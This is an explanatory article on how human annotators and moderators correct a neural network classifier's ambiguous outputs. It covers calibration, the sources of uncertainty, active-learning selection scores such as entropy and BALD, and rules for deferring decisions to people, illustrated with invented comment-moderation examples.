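# Human Teachers and Feedback in Correcting a Neural Network's Ambiguous Classifications

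## What an ambiguous classification is and what a teacher's correction does

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of several classes and gives a probability for each class. A spam filter is a classifier, and so is a language model asked to mark an answer right or wrong. Many classifiers are neural networks, which learn from examples. A developer collects inputs, people called annotators label each one with the correct class, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, until the outputs fit the labels. The annotators act as the network's teachers.

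On some inputs, a trained network may split its probability between two classes or give a wrong answer with near certainty. On others, annotators may disagree about the right class. People can help in all three cases, but a label that fixes one problem may not help with another.

In an invented example, a website uses a network to sort 10,000 new comments into two classes, not abusive and abusive. The network learned from older comments labelled by the site's moderators. A man sent one of the new comments, "I hate you, you bloody genius", to a friend who had just beaten him at chess. Another calls somebody "a total grelk", using a slang word that appeared after the older comments were written. A third reads "People like you should never have children." For each of the first two, the network gives 0.55 to "not abusive" and 0.45 to "abusive". For the third, it gives 0.98 to "not abusive" and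 0.02 to "abusive".

### Scores, confidence and calibration

*Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes how the network computes these probabilities in two steps. The network first computes a raw score for each class, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, so the outputs are positive and add up to 1. For example, scores of 0.2 for "not abusive" and 0 for "abusive" become 1.22 and 1, which become 0.55 and 0.45 after the division. Only the difference between the scores affects the probabilities, so scores of 5.2 and 5 would give the same ones.

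Confidence is the probability that the network gives to its top class, so it is 0.55 for the slang comment. Entropy measures how widely the probability spreads over all the classes. It is the sum of each probability times its logarithm, with the sign reversed. With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits, and its maximum for two classes is 1 bit, at an even split. The slang comment has an entropy of 0.99 bits and the remark about children 0.14. With two classes, confidence and entropy always give the same ranking of comments from least to most ambiguous. With three classes, the rankings can differ. For example, the probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) both give a confidence of 0.5, but their entropies are 1 bit and 1.5 bits.

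Neither number measures whether the network is right. Checking that requires calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) explain in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that of 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. They measure calibration by sorting predictions into bins by confidence, comparing the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers there, and averaging the gaps, with more weight for larger bins. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 comments fall into the top bin with an average confidence of 0.95, and that moderators find 1,700 of those answers right. The accuracy is 85%, so the gap is 10 points. Because the bin holds a fifth of the comments, it adds 2 points to the total error.

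Guo and colleagues found that an older five-layer image network's confidence nearly matched its accuracy, while a 110-layer network was far more confident than accurate. Newer systems still have this problem. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, found that language models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) prompted 15 leading language models to state their confidence, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

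Calibration is also a weaker property than it sounds, because it describes averages. If one comment in ten is abusive, a network that gives every comment (0.9, 0.1) is perfectly calibrated but detects no abuse.

### Three sources of doubt

Machine learning researchers usually divide uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty, which more information cannot remove, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin toss and a Swahili word. Someone who knows no Swahili may think "kichwa" is equally likely to mean head or tail, just as with the coin. A dictionary would remove the uncertainty about the word but not about the toss. For classifiers that learn from human labels, it is useful to divide epistemic uncertainty further.

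The chess comment has **inherent ambiguity**, which means that informed people would still read it differently, so more training data does not remove the doubt. Such cases are common in classifying abuse. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) lists missing context, slang or jargon, and annotators' own beliefs and values among the reasons labels vary. In *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025), annotators used the United Nations definition of hate speech, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.68 on the stance of a text and 0.71 on its sentiment.

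Annotators also disagree more about some categories than others. HateXplain is a collection of posts that annotators sorted into hateful, offensive and normal. According to *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), 42.6% of all disagreement in the collection lies at the boundary between hateful and offensive, and annotators disagreed on 67.9% of offensive posts against 35.5% of normal ones. Classifiers lost more than 22 percentage points of accuracy on the disputed posts, and those trained on majority labels were significantly overconfident in their errors at the boundary. Part of that loss probably comes from how accuracy is measured, since the "right" answer on a disputed post may be a narrow majority that another panel would reverse.

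People can supply a spread of opinion here. If three of five moderators pass the chess comment and two object, the split itself is the information, and a sixth vote will refine the proportion without settling the matter. Some splits, though, come from error. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) gives the example of "Whatever you say, boss." Two annotators both consider sarcasm offensive, but one regularly fails to notice it and so makes an error by his own standard. On "You're being ridiculous", by contrast, two annotators may each be consistent but have different thresholds for what is offensive. Error may account for the smaller share of disagreement. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets of human preferences between language model answers, where more than 30% of the examples contained disagreement and pure annotation error explained fewer than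 a quarter of those.

With "a total grelk", however, the network is unsure because it has seen too few similar examples. More labels would remove this kind of doubt, called **model ignorance**. A moderator who knows the word supplies a missing fact, and after a handful of labelled comments containing "grelk", the network can classify the rest.

The remark about children shows an **underspecified rule**: the training labels fit two or more rules that give different answers on new inputs. Suppose that every abusive comment in the old batch contained a swear word and no harmless one did. The labels then fit both "abusive comments contain swear words" and "abusive comments attack somebody". Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe the idealised form of this situation with the version space, the set of all rules that agree with every label so far. The labels settle a new case only when all the rules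 in this set give the same answer, whatever probability the network outputs.

More training data of the same kind does not resolve the ambiguity. Young (2026) proves this with a small construction in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. There are two kinds of input, A and B, and all the training data is of kind A, where the labels are coin flips. A hidden switch, on or off, fixes the label of every B input. A million A examples carry no information about the switch, but one labelled B example reveals it. The doubt about B is entirely missing knowledge by the standard mathematical measure, yet it never shrinks as training data grows, which the standard definition of missing knowledge says it should. Likewise, another thousand insults with swear words would fit both rules, whereas a moderator who labels one insult without swear words chooses between them.

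One label is enough only if labels contain no noise. Young shows that when they do, the doubt shrinks geometrically with each further example of the right kind. Real data is also rarely as pure as the constructed example and will contain some clean-worded insults by chance, but these may be too rare to matter. If 20 of the 10,000 comments are clean-worded insults, a random sample of 50 has about a 90% chance of containing none.

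An underspecified rule is the most dangerous of the three sources because the output may show no sign of it. The network was 98% confident about the remark on children. A calibration test on comments like the old batch would contain no clean-worded insults, so it would find nothing wrong. Young makes the stronger point that even an ideal predictor that hedges evenly between the possible rules passes every calibration check. Comparing several networks does not help either. Young trained groups of eight small networks on a noisy version of the construction and measured how much the members disagreed, a common measure of missing knowledge. The disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 during training, while the true value stayed at 0.368.

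When the network does show doubt, its scores don't show the cause. The chess comment and the slang comment both got (0.55, 0.45), so somebody has to read them to tell the two cases apart. More elaborate estimates that try to separate the two classic kinds of doubt have not done well in practice. In *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) report experiments in which the two estimates rose and fell almost together, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999.

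### What a correction changes

Suppose a moderator labels the slang comment abusive. Training uses this label to change the network through a loss, a number that grows as the network's output gets further from the label. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the labelled class. Here it is −ln 0.45, or about 0.80.

The algorithm then needs the gradient, which tells how fast the loss would rise if each score rose a little. Write s₁ and s₂ for the two scores and p for the network's probabilities. Write y for the label as a list with a 1 at the labelled class and a 0 elsewhere, so that "abusive" is (0, 1). Substituting the softmax into the loss gives

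loss = ln(e^s₁ + e^s₂) − s₂.

The derivative of the logarithm with respect to each score is the softmax probability of that class, and the last term subtracts 1 for the labelled class. The gradient on the scores is therefore p − y, or prediction minus observation:

(0.55, 0.45) − (0, 1) = (0.55, −0.55).

Training steps against the gradient, so the first score falls and the second rises. If a step of size 1 acted on the scores directly, they would move from (0.2, 0) to (−0.35, 0.55), and the probabilities from (0.55, 0.45) to (0.29, 0.71). In reality, the algorithm passes the gradient back to the weights and adjusts those. Since the same weights are used for many comments, labeling one comment that contains "grelk" also changes the output for other comments that contain the word, whether the label is right or wrong.

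The size of the correction depends on how wrong the network was. If a moderator labels the remark about children abusive, the gradient is (0.98, −0.98) and the loss is 3.9. If the network had already given 0.98 to "abusive", the gradient would be only (0.02, 0.98) − (0, 1) = (0.02, −0.02).

*Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) describes the label as a clamp that corrects the network strongly while the wrong classes still have probability, and very little once the right class dominates. When someone labels them, confident errors therefore receive the strongest corrections.

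With a label of this kind, training always pushes the network towards higher confidence, because p − y reaches zero only at a probability of exactly 1. Guo and colleagues attribute overconfidence partly to this effect, since a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still lower the loss by raising its confidence. For the chess comment, one moderator's verdict wrongly pushes the network towards a certainty that the moderators as a group do not have. The formula also works with a soft label, such as (0.6, 0.4) for a three-to-two vote, and the loss is then lowest when the network gives exactly those probabilities.

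The gradient p − y depends on the value of y, not on where y came from. If the network's own top class replaces the moderator's label on the slang comment, y becomes (1, 0), the gradient becomes (−0.45, 0.45), and the step strengthens the answer the network already gave.

### External references

A correction therefore needs an external reference, a source of correct answers that does not depend on the model being checked. The label this source gives is the gold label. For the website, the main external reference is human judgement. A later outcome can also be one, such as when the recipient of a comment reports it or a patient turns out to have the disease. When a language model writes a program, a test can run the code and compare its results with known answers. In mathematics, a proof can settle whether a statement is true.

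Each kind has limits. Outcomes arrive late, a test covers only the cases somebody wrote down, and a proof settles only the statement as written. Independence is also easy to lose. Moderators who see the network's verdict before they decide may lean towards it, and recipients can report only the comments the network let through.

Which inputs count as ambiguous also depends on the choice of reference. Moderators who see only the text of the chess comment will disagree about it, but they may all agree if they also see the game and the friendly messages that came before. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with two classes that overlap when the data has one feature and separate cleanly when it has two. They treat doubt as irreducible only within a given setting. Kirchhof and colleagues add that doubt about an unclear question is no longer irreducible once a system can ask the user what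 he meant.

Changing the reference can change the answer, as can adding context. The chess comment is unambiguously abusive if the website's reference is a written policy that bans every expression of hatred, including jokes, but harmless if the reference is the friend who received it. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) notes that some phrases are acceptable in one group and offensive in another, so a panel from a single group may find no ambiguity where a mixed panel finds a lot.

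*From Ground Truth to Measurement* recommends a model with one correct answer per item when annotators disagree mainly because the items are difficult. If the disagreement depends on who is labeling, it recommends an approach that takes account of who gave each label. Under that approach, "You're being ridiculous" can be offensive to one annotator and inoffensive to another, without either being unsure.

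## Finding the cases that people should label

Suppose the website's moderators have time to label 1,000 of the 10,000 new comments. If they pick at random, they will spend most of that time confirming answers the network already gets right. The usual alternative is to compute an uncertainty score for every comment from the network's probabilities, then label the comments with the highest scores. Computing the scores takes little effort because it requires no labels, but for the same reason the scores can identify only uncertainty that appears in the network's output.

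### Scores from one network

*Exploiting Counter-Examples for Active Learning with Partial labels* (2023) lists three simple scores. Here, p₁ is the probability of the top class and p₂ is that of the runner-up.

- Least confidence = 1 − p₁
- Margin = p₁ − p₂
- Entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, summed over all classes

A high value means doubt for least confidence and entropy, while for the margin a low value does. With two classes, the margin ranks the comments just as the other two scores do, but with more classes each score can favour a different comment. Suppose the website splits "abusive" into "offensive" and "hateful", and the network gives these probabilities for three comments:

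| Comment | Probabilities | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.49, 0.49, 0.02) | 0.51 | 0 | 1.12 |
| B | (0.45, 0.40, 0.15) | 0.55 | 0.05 | 1.46 |
| C | (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.50 |

A moderator with time to label only one comment would choose A by margin, B by least confidence and C by entropy. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) points out that the margin measures confusion between one pair of classes, whereas entropy covers all of them. For comment A, the third class is nearly ruled out, and one more label could easily change the top answer. For comment C, the top answer is fairly safe, but no alternative stands out.

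### Scores from several networks

One network's output cannot separate the chess comment from the slang comment, but training several networks provides more information. A developer can train the same design several times, each time with different random starting weights and a different order of examples. Monte Carlo dropout, which requires less computation, runs one network many times and switches off a random part of it on each run. With either method, the predictions should agree wherever the training examples determine the answer and may differ wherever they don't.

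The simplest way to measure disagreement between the networks is to count each network's top class as a vote and compute the entropy of the votes. This ignores each network's confidence. If one network outputs probabilities of (0.51, 0.49) and another (0.49, 0.51), the votes split evenly and the vote entropy is at its maximum of 1 bit, although the two outputs are almost identical.

BALD, short for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, uses the full probabilities:

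BALD = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the single predictions.

*BALD-SAM* (2026), which adapts the score to marking up objects in images, describes the first term as the total uncertainty and the second as the ambiguity of the data. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the uncertainty that comes from the networks' disagreement. This difference is also a mutual information, the average number of bits that this comment's label would reveal about which of the networks is right.

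Two networks are enough to see how it works.

| Network 1 | Network 2 | Total entropy | Average entropy | BALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

The average prediction is (0.5, 0.5) in every row, so the total entropy is always 1 bit. In the top row, both networks give even odds, so there is no disagreement for a label to settle. Inherent ambiguity should produce this pattern. In the middle row, each network assigns probability 1 to a different class. One of them must be wrong, and a single label shows which, so this is the pattern of model ignorance. The bottom row is a mixture of the two patterns.

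That reading depends on the networks' probabilities being sensible. Training on single labels pushes those probabilities towards 0 or 1, so two networks may well give opposite answers to the chess comment, each with near certainty. BALD would then be high, which would suggest ignorance when the real cause is ambiguity. BALD can also fail to detect ignorance, as Young's eight networks showed. If every network has learned the same wrong rule, they will all pass "People like you should never have children", and BALD will be close to zero.

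### Do the scores find what people find ambiguous?

Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, tested this on two sets of images. CIFAR-10H has 10,000 tiny photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, each labeled by about 51 people. FER+ has small grey pictures of faces, each sorted by up to ten people into eight emotions, with 3,572 pictures in its test set. The researchers took eight pretrained vision models from three families and trained them further on one label per image. They measured the entropy of the human votes on each test image and compared it with the models' uncertainty scores.

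The main measure was the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if the models' scores rank the images in the same order as human disagreement does, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. For single models it ranged from 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and from 0.41 to 0.55 on FER+. Averaging the entropy over all eight models raised it to 0.36 and 0.57. The entropy of the models' votes gave lower correlations, 0.32 and 0.42, partly because it is zero whenever all eight models agree, as they do on 83.5% of CIFAR-10H images.

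On 50.4% of the CIFAR-10H images and 33.5% of the FER+ images, all eight models chose the same class while the annotators disagreed. No score based on the models' votes can find these images. Requiring higher confidence helps only a little. Singh and Pakrashi examined the images with an average confidence above 0.95, which made up 84% of CIFAR-10H and 49% of FER+. The models hardly disagreed on these images, but human disagreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.057 in CIFAR-10H, compared with 0.075 for the whole dataset, and 0.156 in FER+, compared with 0.247 for the whole dataset.

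The 50.4% figure makes the problem look worse than it is, because one stray vote among 51 raters is enough to count an image as divided. If each rater clicked the wrong class 2% of the time, 64% of the images would have at least one dissenting vote, which matches the share on which the annotators actually divided. Slips can't explain all the disagreement, since the dissenting votes tend to fall on similar animals, such as deer and horse or cat and dog. But many of these images are probably not ambiguous in any useful sense, and a majority of the models misclassified only 8 of the 5,044. Stray votes also add noise to the human ordering of the easy images, which probably lowers the rank correlation.

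The FER+ result is stronger evidence. With ten raters and the same 2% rate of slips, slips alone would cause disagreement on only about 18% of the faces, but the annotators disagreed on 72%. The models were wrong on 103 of the 1,195 faces where they were unanimous and the annotators were not.

The models' uncertainty matches people's more closely for classes than for individual images. Annotators disagreed most about contempt, disgust and fear on FER+ and about deer and cat on CIFAR-10H, and the models' disagreement followed the same order. A developer could therefore use the scores to find the classes that people disagree about, though the scores are poor at identifying individual ambiguous images.

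### Why another study found a closer match

In *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, Inoshita and Ueno (2026) report a higher correlation on almost the same test faces. They wanted to separate faces that people find ambiguous from inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as blurred or noisy pictures. They trained five copies of DINOv2, a large pretrained vision model, and split the total entropy into the two parts that BALD uses. Human disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the average entropy, which should reflect ambiguity, and 0.59 with the BALD part, which should reflect missing knowledge.

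Differences in dataset and averaging explain most of the gap between 0.66 and Singh and Pakrashi's headline range. Their lower figures come from CIFAR-10H, so the fair comparison is with their FER+ results. The 0.66 is an average over five networks, and their average over eight networks on the FER+ faces was 0.57, which leaves a difference of less than 0.1.

Better networks may partly explain the closer match. The five DINOv2 copies together classified 85.7% of the faces correctly, compared with about 78% for the two MobileNet models in the other study. A weak network gives uncertain classifications for many faces that people find easy, which reduces the match between its uncertainty and theirs.

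The two studies also defined human disagreement differently. Inoshita and Ueno used 1 minus the share of votes for the most popular class, so a 7-3 vote and a 7-1-1-1 vote both score 0.3. Singh and Pakrashi used entropy, which is much higher for the second vote (1.36 bits) than for the first (0.88 bits). This difference could have raised or lowered the correlation, and neither study tried the other's measure, so we don't know how much of the gap it explains.

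Inoshita and Ueno achieved only a slight separation between the two estimates. They measured how often a corrupted picture scored higher than a clean one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. Averaged over their main tests, the rate was 59.9% for BALD and 58.7% for the average entropy. BALD did better with severe corruption (70%) and with pictures that were not faces (75%), but it was worse than plain confidence at detecting faces with the middle covered. It also had a correlation of 0.59 with human disagreement, which a pure measure of missing knowledge should not have. This fits the finding of Kirchhof and colleagues that the two estimates tend to rise and fall together.

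### Training on divided votes

Both image studies trained their networks on one label per image, usually the majority label. A single label doesn't record how people's votes were divided, so a network trained on it is unlikely to reproduce that division. Some of the mismatch may therefore come from the labels rather than from the scores.

Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, tested this with handwritten digits. For each image, about six of the 480 participants answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten possible digits. The researchers then trained small networks on either the majority answer or the full spread of answers (soft labels). Networks tended to be less confident on images that more people were unsure about, and this relationship was stronger with soft labels, with a rank correlation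 of about −0.6 to −0.7, compared with −0.34 to −0.47 for majority labels. The researchers measured these correlations over the last five passes of training, so the figures may partly reflect how closely the networks had fitted the votes.

They also used digits that a computer had blended to look ambiguous, with label probabilities assigned by another network. When people labeled these digits, the majority label changed for about a third. In networks trained on the other network's probabilities, confidence was almost unrelated to human doubt. People may easily recognize an image that is ambiguous to a network.

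On new examples the gains are smaller. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, compared the entropy of networks' predictions with the entropy of annotators' votes. On a set of CIFAR-10H images chosen to include more disputed ones, training on soft labels raised the correlation from 0.35 to 0.49. On ChaosNLI, where 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, it rose from 0.13 to 0.28. These are Pearson correlations, which compare values rather than their order, so they aren't directly comparable with the rank correlations above. Still, 0.28 is low for a network trained on the opinions of 100 people per example.

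One result, however, favors majority labels over soft ones. In *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, Inoshita and Ueno (2026) classified the emotions in online comments and checked whether their networks' uncertainty was higher for the emotions that annotators disputed more. The correlation across emotions was 0.56 with majority labels and 0.49 with soft labels, and it was also higher with majority labels for three other methods. But with only 23 emotions to compare, the margins of error are very wide.

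Even a perfect rank correlation doesn't show that a network can predict how annotators will split. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) treats ranking items by disagreement and predicting the actual split as separate abilities. Suppose annotators divide 50/50, 70/30 and 90/10 on three comments, and a network gives its top class 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99. The ranking is perfect, so the most disputed comment would go to the moderators first. But 0.95 is a poor forecast of a 50/50 vote, and a rule that sends moderators only the comments scored below 0.9 would send none of these.

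### The active-learning loop

Active learning is training in which the algorithm chooses which examples people should label next. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, describe it as a cycle that runs until the budget is gone or the network is accurate enough. For the website, it might go like this:

1. Train the network on the comments that already have labels, such as 500 from the old batch.
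2. Compute an uncertainty score for each of the 10,000 comments in the unlabelled pool.
3. Pick the 100 comments with the highest scores.
4. Have the moderators label them.
5. Move them from the pool to the training set and return to step 1.

Ten rounds would use up the moderators' 1,000 labels. The network changes after every round, so the scores do too. If the first batch contains enough comments with "grelk", the network then classifies comments with that word confidently, the remaining ones move down the list, and the moderators label other comments in the next batch.

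Picking by entropy is the most familiar version, and *Learning Active Learning from Data* (2017) notes that it has often done well despite its simplicity. The gains can be modest, however. In a comparison in *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025), random selection ended at 61.9% accuracy, BALD at 62.8%, and least confidence and margin at 63.4%. The best of the standard methods, which picks examples that differ from one another, reached 64.0%. With three quarters of the labels, it had already passed random selection's final accuracy and margin had nearly matched it, so a good selection method saved about a quarter of the labels.

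### When the loop picks comments that nobody can settle

Gruber and colleagues list the assumptions behind the standard loop: that each example has one true label, that annotators give that label without error, and that every example costs the same to label. When informed people disagree about a label, the first assumption fails, and the loop can waste much of the labeling budget.

Suppose that the pool contains 300 friendly insults like the chess comment, each with an entropy of 0.99 bits, and 200 comments with new slang, each at 0.95 bits. Everything else scores lower. A loop that picks the 100 highest-scoring comments in each round will pick only friendly insults for the first three rounds. The moderators will use nearly a third of their time on these insults before they see any new slang.

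The labels from those rounds will barely change the network's predictions. If moderators are evenly split on such comments and the network gives (0.5, 0.5), then a label of "not abusive" produces the gradient (0.5, 0.5) − (1, 0) = (−0.5, 0.5), and a label of "abusive" produces (0.5, −0.5). Over many comments the two cancel. The network already gives the right probabilities, so it stays at even odds, and any new friendly insult will again go to the top of the list. The slang comments have slightly lower scores, but labeling a few of them would be enough for the network to classify the rest.

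*Epistemic Uncertainty Sampling* (2019) therefore proposes ranking examples only by the part of the uncertainty that more data would reduce, and conjectures that this part better reflects how useful a label will be. BALD uses the same idea. In the two-network example, it gives the friendly insult 0 bits and the slang comment up to 1 bit, even though their total entropy is the same.

Gruber and colleagues conclude that plain entropy selection is unsuitable wherever people legitimately disagree. Their paper is a survey with no experiments of its own, but it describes a remedy that Baumler and colleagues proposed in 2023. A developer first trains a separate model to predict how much annotators will disagree about an example. The loop then picks the examples where this prediction differs most from the classifier's entropy.

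The classifier's entropy is 0.99 bits for both the chess comment and the slang comment. If the second model predicts a three-to-two vote on the chess comment, which has an entropy of 0.97, the gap is only 0.02 and the loop skips the comment. If it predicts near-agreement on the slang comment, at 0.1 bits, the gap is 0.89 and the comment goes to the moderators. The method also works in reverse. If the classifier passes a comment with 98% confidence, at 0.14 bits, but people are likely to split on it, the gap is more than 0.8. Singh and Pakrashi found faces of this sort in a third of FER+.

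The second model needs training data with several votes per example, which many projects lack. The remedy also wouldn't select the remark about children for labeling. The classifier is confident that the comment is harmless and moderators all agree that it is abusive, so both entropies are low and the gap between them is small, even though the classifier is wrong.

Gruber and colleagues would also have the loop choose who labels each example, to avoid treating one person's threshold as everybody's. If "You're being ridiculous" offends one moderator and not another, the label depends on which of them gets the comment.

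### An experiment in which BALD collapsed

If inherent ambiguity were the only difficulty, BALD should beat entropy on tasks where people disagree a lot. Inoshita and Ueno tested this directly in their study of emotions in text. They used GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments in which three to five annotators per comment chose from 28 categories, including "neutral". They added a small output layer to RoBERTa, a pretrained language model whose weights they kept frozen. Instead of training several full networks, they drew 30 versions of this layer and measured how much the versions disagreed.

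The loop ran for 20 rounds of 500 comments, so it bought 10,000 labels. Inoshita and Ueno ran each method three times, and these were the final accuracies:

| Selection | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 46.1% | 45.7% | 45.7% |
| Random | 45.6% | 45.3% | 45.4% |
| BALD | 29.7% | 8.4% | 20.1% |

About a third of the training comments are labeled "neutral", so a classifier that always answered "neutral" would probably have beaten BALD in all three runs.

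Inoshita and Ueno blame the uneven class sizes. "Neutral" has 14,219 training examples, while "grief" has 77. Because the network was trained on few examples of the rare emotions, the versions of the output layer disagree most about comments that might express them, and BALD keeps picking those comments. The training set fills up with rare emotions, and the network gets worse at recognizing the common ones. If they are right, BALD did find model ignorance, but about classes that hardly affect overall accuracy.

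Another possible cause is the way the two researchers measured disagreement. In their study of faces, they tried the same sampling method on a frozen network, but its estimates of missing knowledge were useless because they didn't change when the pictures were corrupted. They therefore trained five full networks for that study. The text experiment used a frozen network. Its disagreement score picked out wrong answers somewhat better than chance, but another way of producing the networks might have changed the result. The experiment had no arm with full networks and none that forced variety within a batch, so its results don't show which of the two explanations is right.

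BALD does sometimes beat random selection, as it did by almost a point in the comparison from *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning*. The more general lesson may come from the other two rows of the table, where entropy beat random selection by less than half a percentage point after 10,000 labels on a task with heavy disagreement. A gain that small is roughly what one would expect if people couldn't settle many of the highest-entropy comments either, though Inoshita and Ueno did not check this.

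### Choosing a score, a batch size and a share of random picks

Margin is a reasonable default for a developer who has one network and more than two classes and wants the top answer to be right. BALD is worth the extra computation if the developer can train several full networks and the classes are of similar size. Otherwise, the GoEmotions result is a good reason to compare BALD with a simpler method first.

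It makes sense to test any score before relying on it, as Singh and Pakrashi did. They advise developers to check model uncertainty against examples that several people have labeled. For the website, five moderators could label the same 200 comments, which would use the whole 1,000-label budget, or three could label the same 100, which would use less than a third of it. If the network's entropy is high mostly on comments where the moderators disagree, the loop will request labels that don't resolve the ambiguity. If entropy is high where they agree, it reflects what the network hasn't learned, and the loop should help.

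The batch size is a compromise. With one comment per round, every choice uses everything learned so far, but the network has to train 1,000 times while the moderators wait. Larger batches reduce the waiting but contain more repetitive comments. If 60 comments contain "grelk", they have similar scores and may all land in the same batch of 100, although labeling five would have been enough.

The two-network example shows why adding up the scores is misleading. If the networks are certain of opposite answers on all 60 comments, each comment has a BALD score of 1 bit, which makes 60 bits in total. But the first label reveals which network is right, so the other 59 add no information. BatchBALD, a later version, scores the batch as a whole, so it counts that bit only once. Grouping similar comments and taking only a few from each group also helps, and takes less computation. Small batches matter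 most in the early rounds, when the network is inaccurate and its scores change a lot after each training run.

Finally, the developer must choose how many examples to pick without regard to the score. *Model Exploration with Cost-Aware Learning* (2020) calls a loop greedy if it always follows the score, and ε-greedy if, with a small probability ε, it explores examples that the network probably classifies correctly already. The paper doesn't recommend a value of ε, and the right one depends on how far the developer trusts the score. Picking at random is a simple way to explore. Replacing every pick with a random one lost at most about 2 points of accuracy in the comparison above and less than half a point on GoEmotions, so replacing one in ten should have little effect.

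Random picks also help the developer notice when the loop is going wrong. If "grief" makes up 0.2% of the random picks but 10% of the examples chosen by score, the score is selecting too many examples of a rare class, and the developer can step in before accuracy falls. Random picks can also give an unbiased estimate of accuracy, because they reflect the pool's real proportions, if the developer keeps them out of training.

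Random sampling and uncertainty scores are much less effective for finding rare errors that the network makes with confidence. If the pool contains only 20 insults without swear words, 100 random picks will probably miss them all, and choosing cases by uncertainty score will miss them too. To find them, somebody has to suspect that the network relies on swear words and search for insults that have none.

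## Handing a decision to a person while the system is in use

Active learning improves the network before the website relies on it. Once the network is judging live comments, moderators can still help by taking over individual decisions, which is called deferral. Each decision takes a moderator time, and the moderator may do no better than the network on a doubtful comment, so the website needs a rule for which comments to hand over.

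### Chow's rule

The standard rule goes back to C. K. Chow, who in 1957 studied character-recognition systems that could refuse to name a character. If a refusal carries a fixed penalty, the system should refuse whenever its chance of error is higher than that penalty.

When a person takes over the refused cases, the cost has two parts, because the person needs time and may also be wrong. Count each wrong verdict as a cost of 1. Write m for the model's chance of error on a comment, h for the person's chance of error and c for the cost of asking. If the model keeps the comment, the expected cost is m. If it hands the comment over, the expected cost is h + c. The system should therefore defer when

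m > h + c.

Suppose a moderator's check costs the website €0.50 and a wrong verdict costs it €10. The cost of asking, c, is then 0.05 of the cost of an error. If the model's chance of error on a comment is 0.20 and the moderator's is 0.10, the expected cost of deferring is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. This is less than 0.20, so the system should defer. On 1,000 such comments, the model would make 200 errors. The moderators would make 100, and their time would cost as much as another 50, so deferring saves the website the equivalent of 50 errors.

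*When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) states the same rule in terms of accuracy. The system should defer only if the expert's accuracy exceeds the classifier's by at least c. If the person is no more accurate than the model, h + c cannot be less than m, so deferral gains nothing even when c is zero.

The rule gives different answers for the three invented comments, with c at 0.05:

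| Comment | Model's error (m) | Moderator's error (h) | h + c | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a total grelk" | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.10 | Defer |
| "I hate you, you bloody genius" | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.45 | No gain |
| "People like you should never have children" | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | Keep |

The model is unsure about two comments, but only the slang one is worth sending to a moderator. Moderators split three to two on the chess comment, so one picked at random would disagree with the majority 40% of the time.

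A simple confidence threshold would treat these two comments alike. It matches Chow's rule only if the person's chance of error is the same on every input. A model's uncertainty is also only weakly linked to people's, so the website has to estimate h separately, for example from moderators' past answers on comments with gold labels.

In the last row, the value of m comes from the network's misplaced confidence, so deferral misses this error just as active learning does.

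### Training the classifier and the hand-over rule together

Chow's rule works with a finished classifier. In learning to defer, which Madras and colleagues introduced in 2018, a developer trains the classifier together with a second function, r, that decides who answers. It equals 1 if the person answers and 0 if the model does. The loss for one comment is

loss = (1 − r) × [model wrong] + r × ([person wrong] + c),

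where each square bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if it is false. According to Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, most research on the method sets c to zero.

Joint training lets the classifier specialise. A small network that can't learn every kind of comment may do better if it learns the ones moderators find hard and leaves the rest to them. But the training data must then include a person's answer to each example as well as the correct label.

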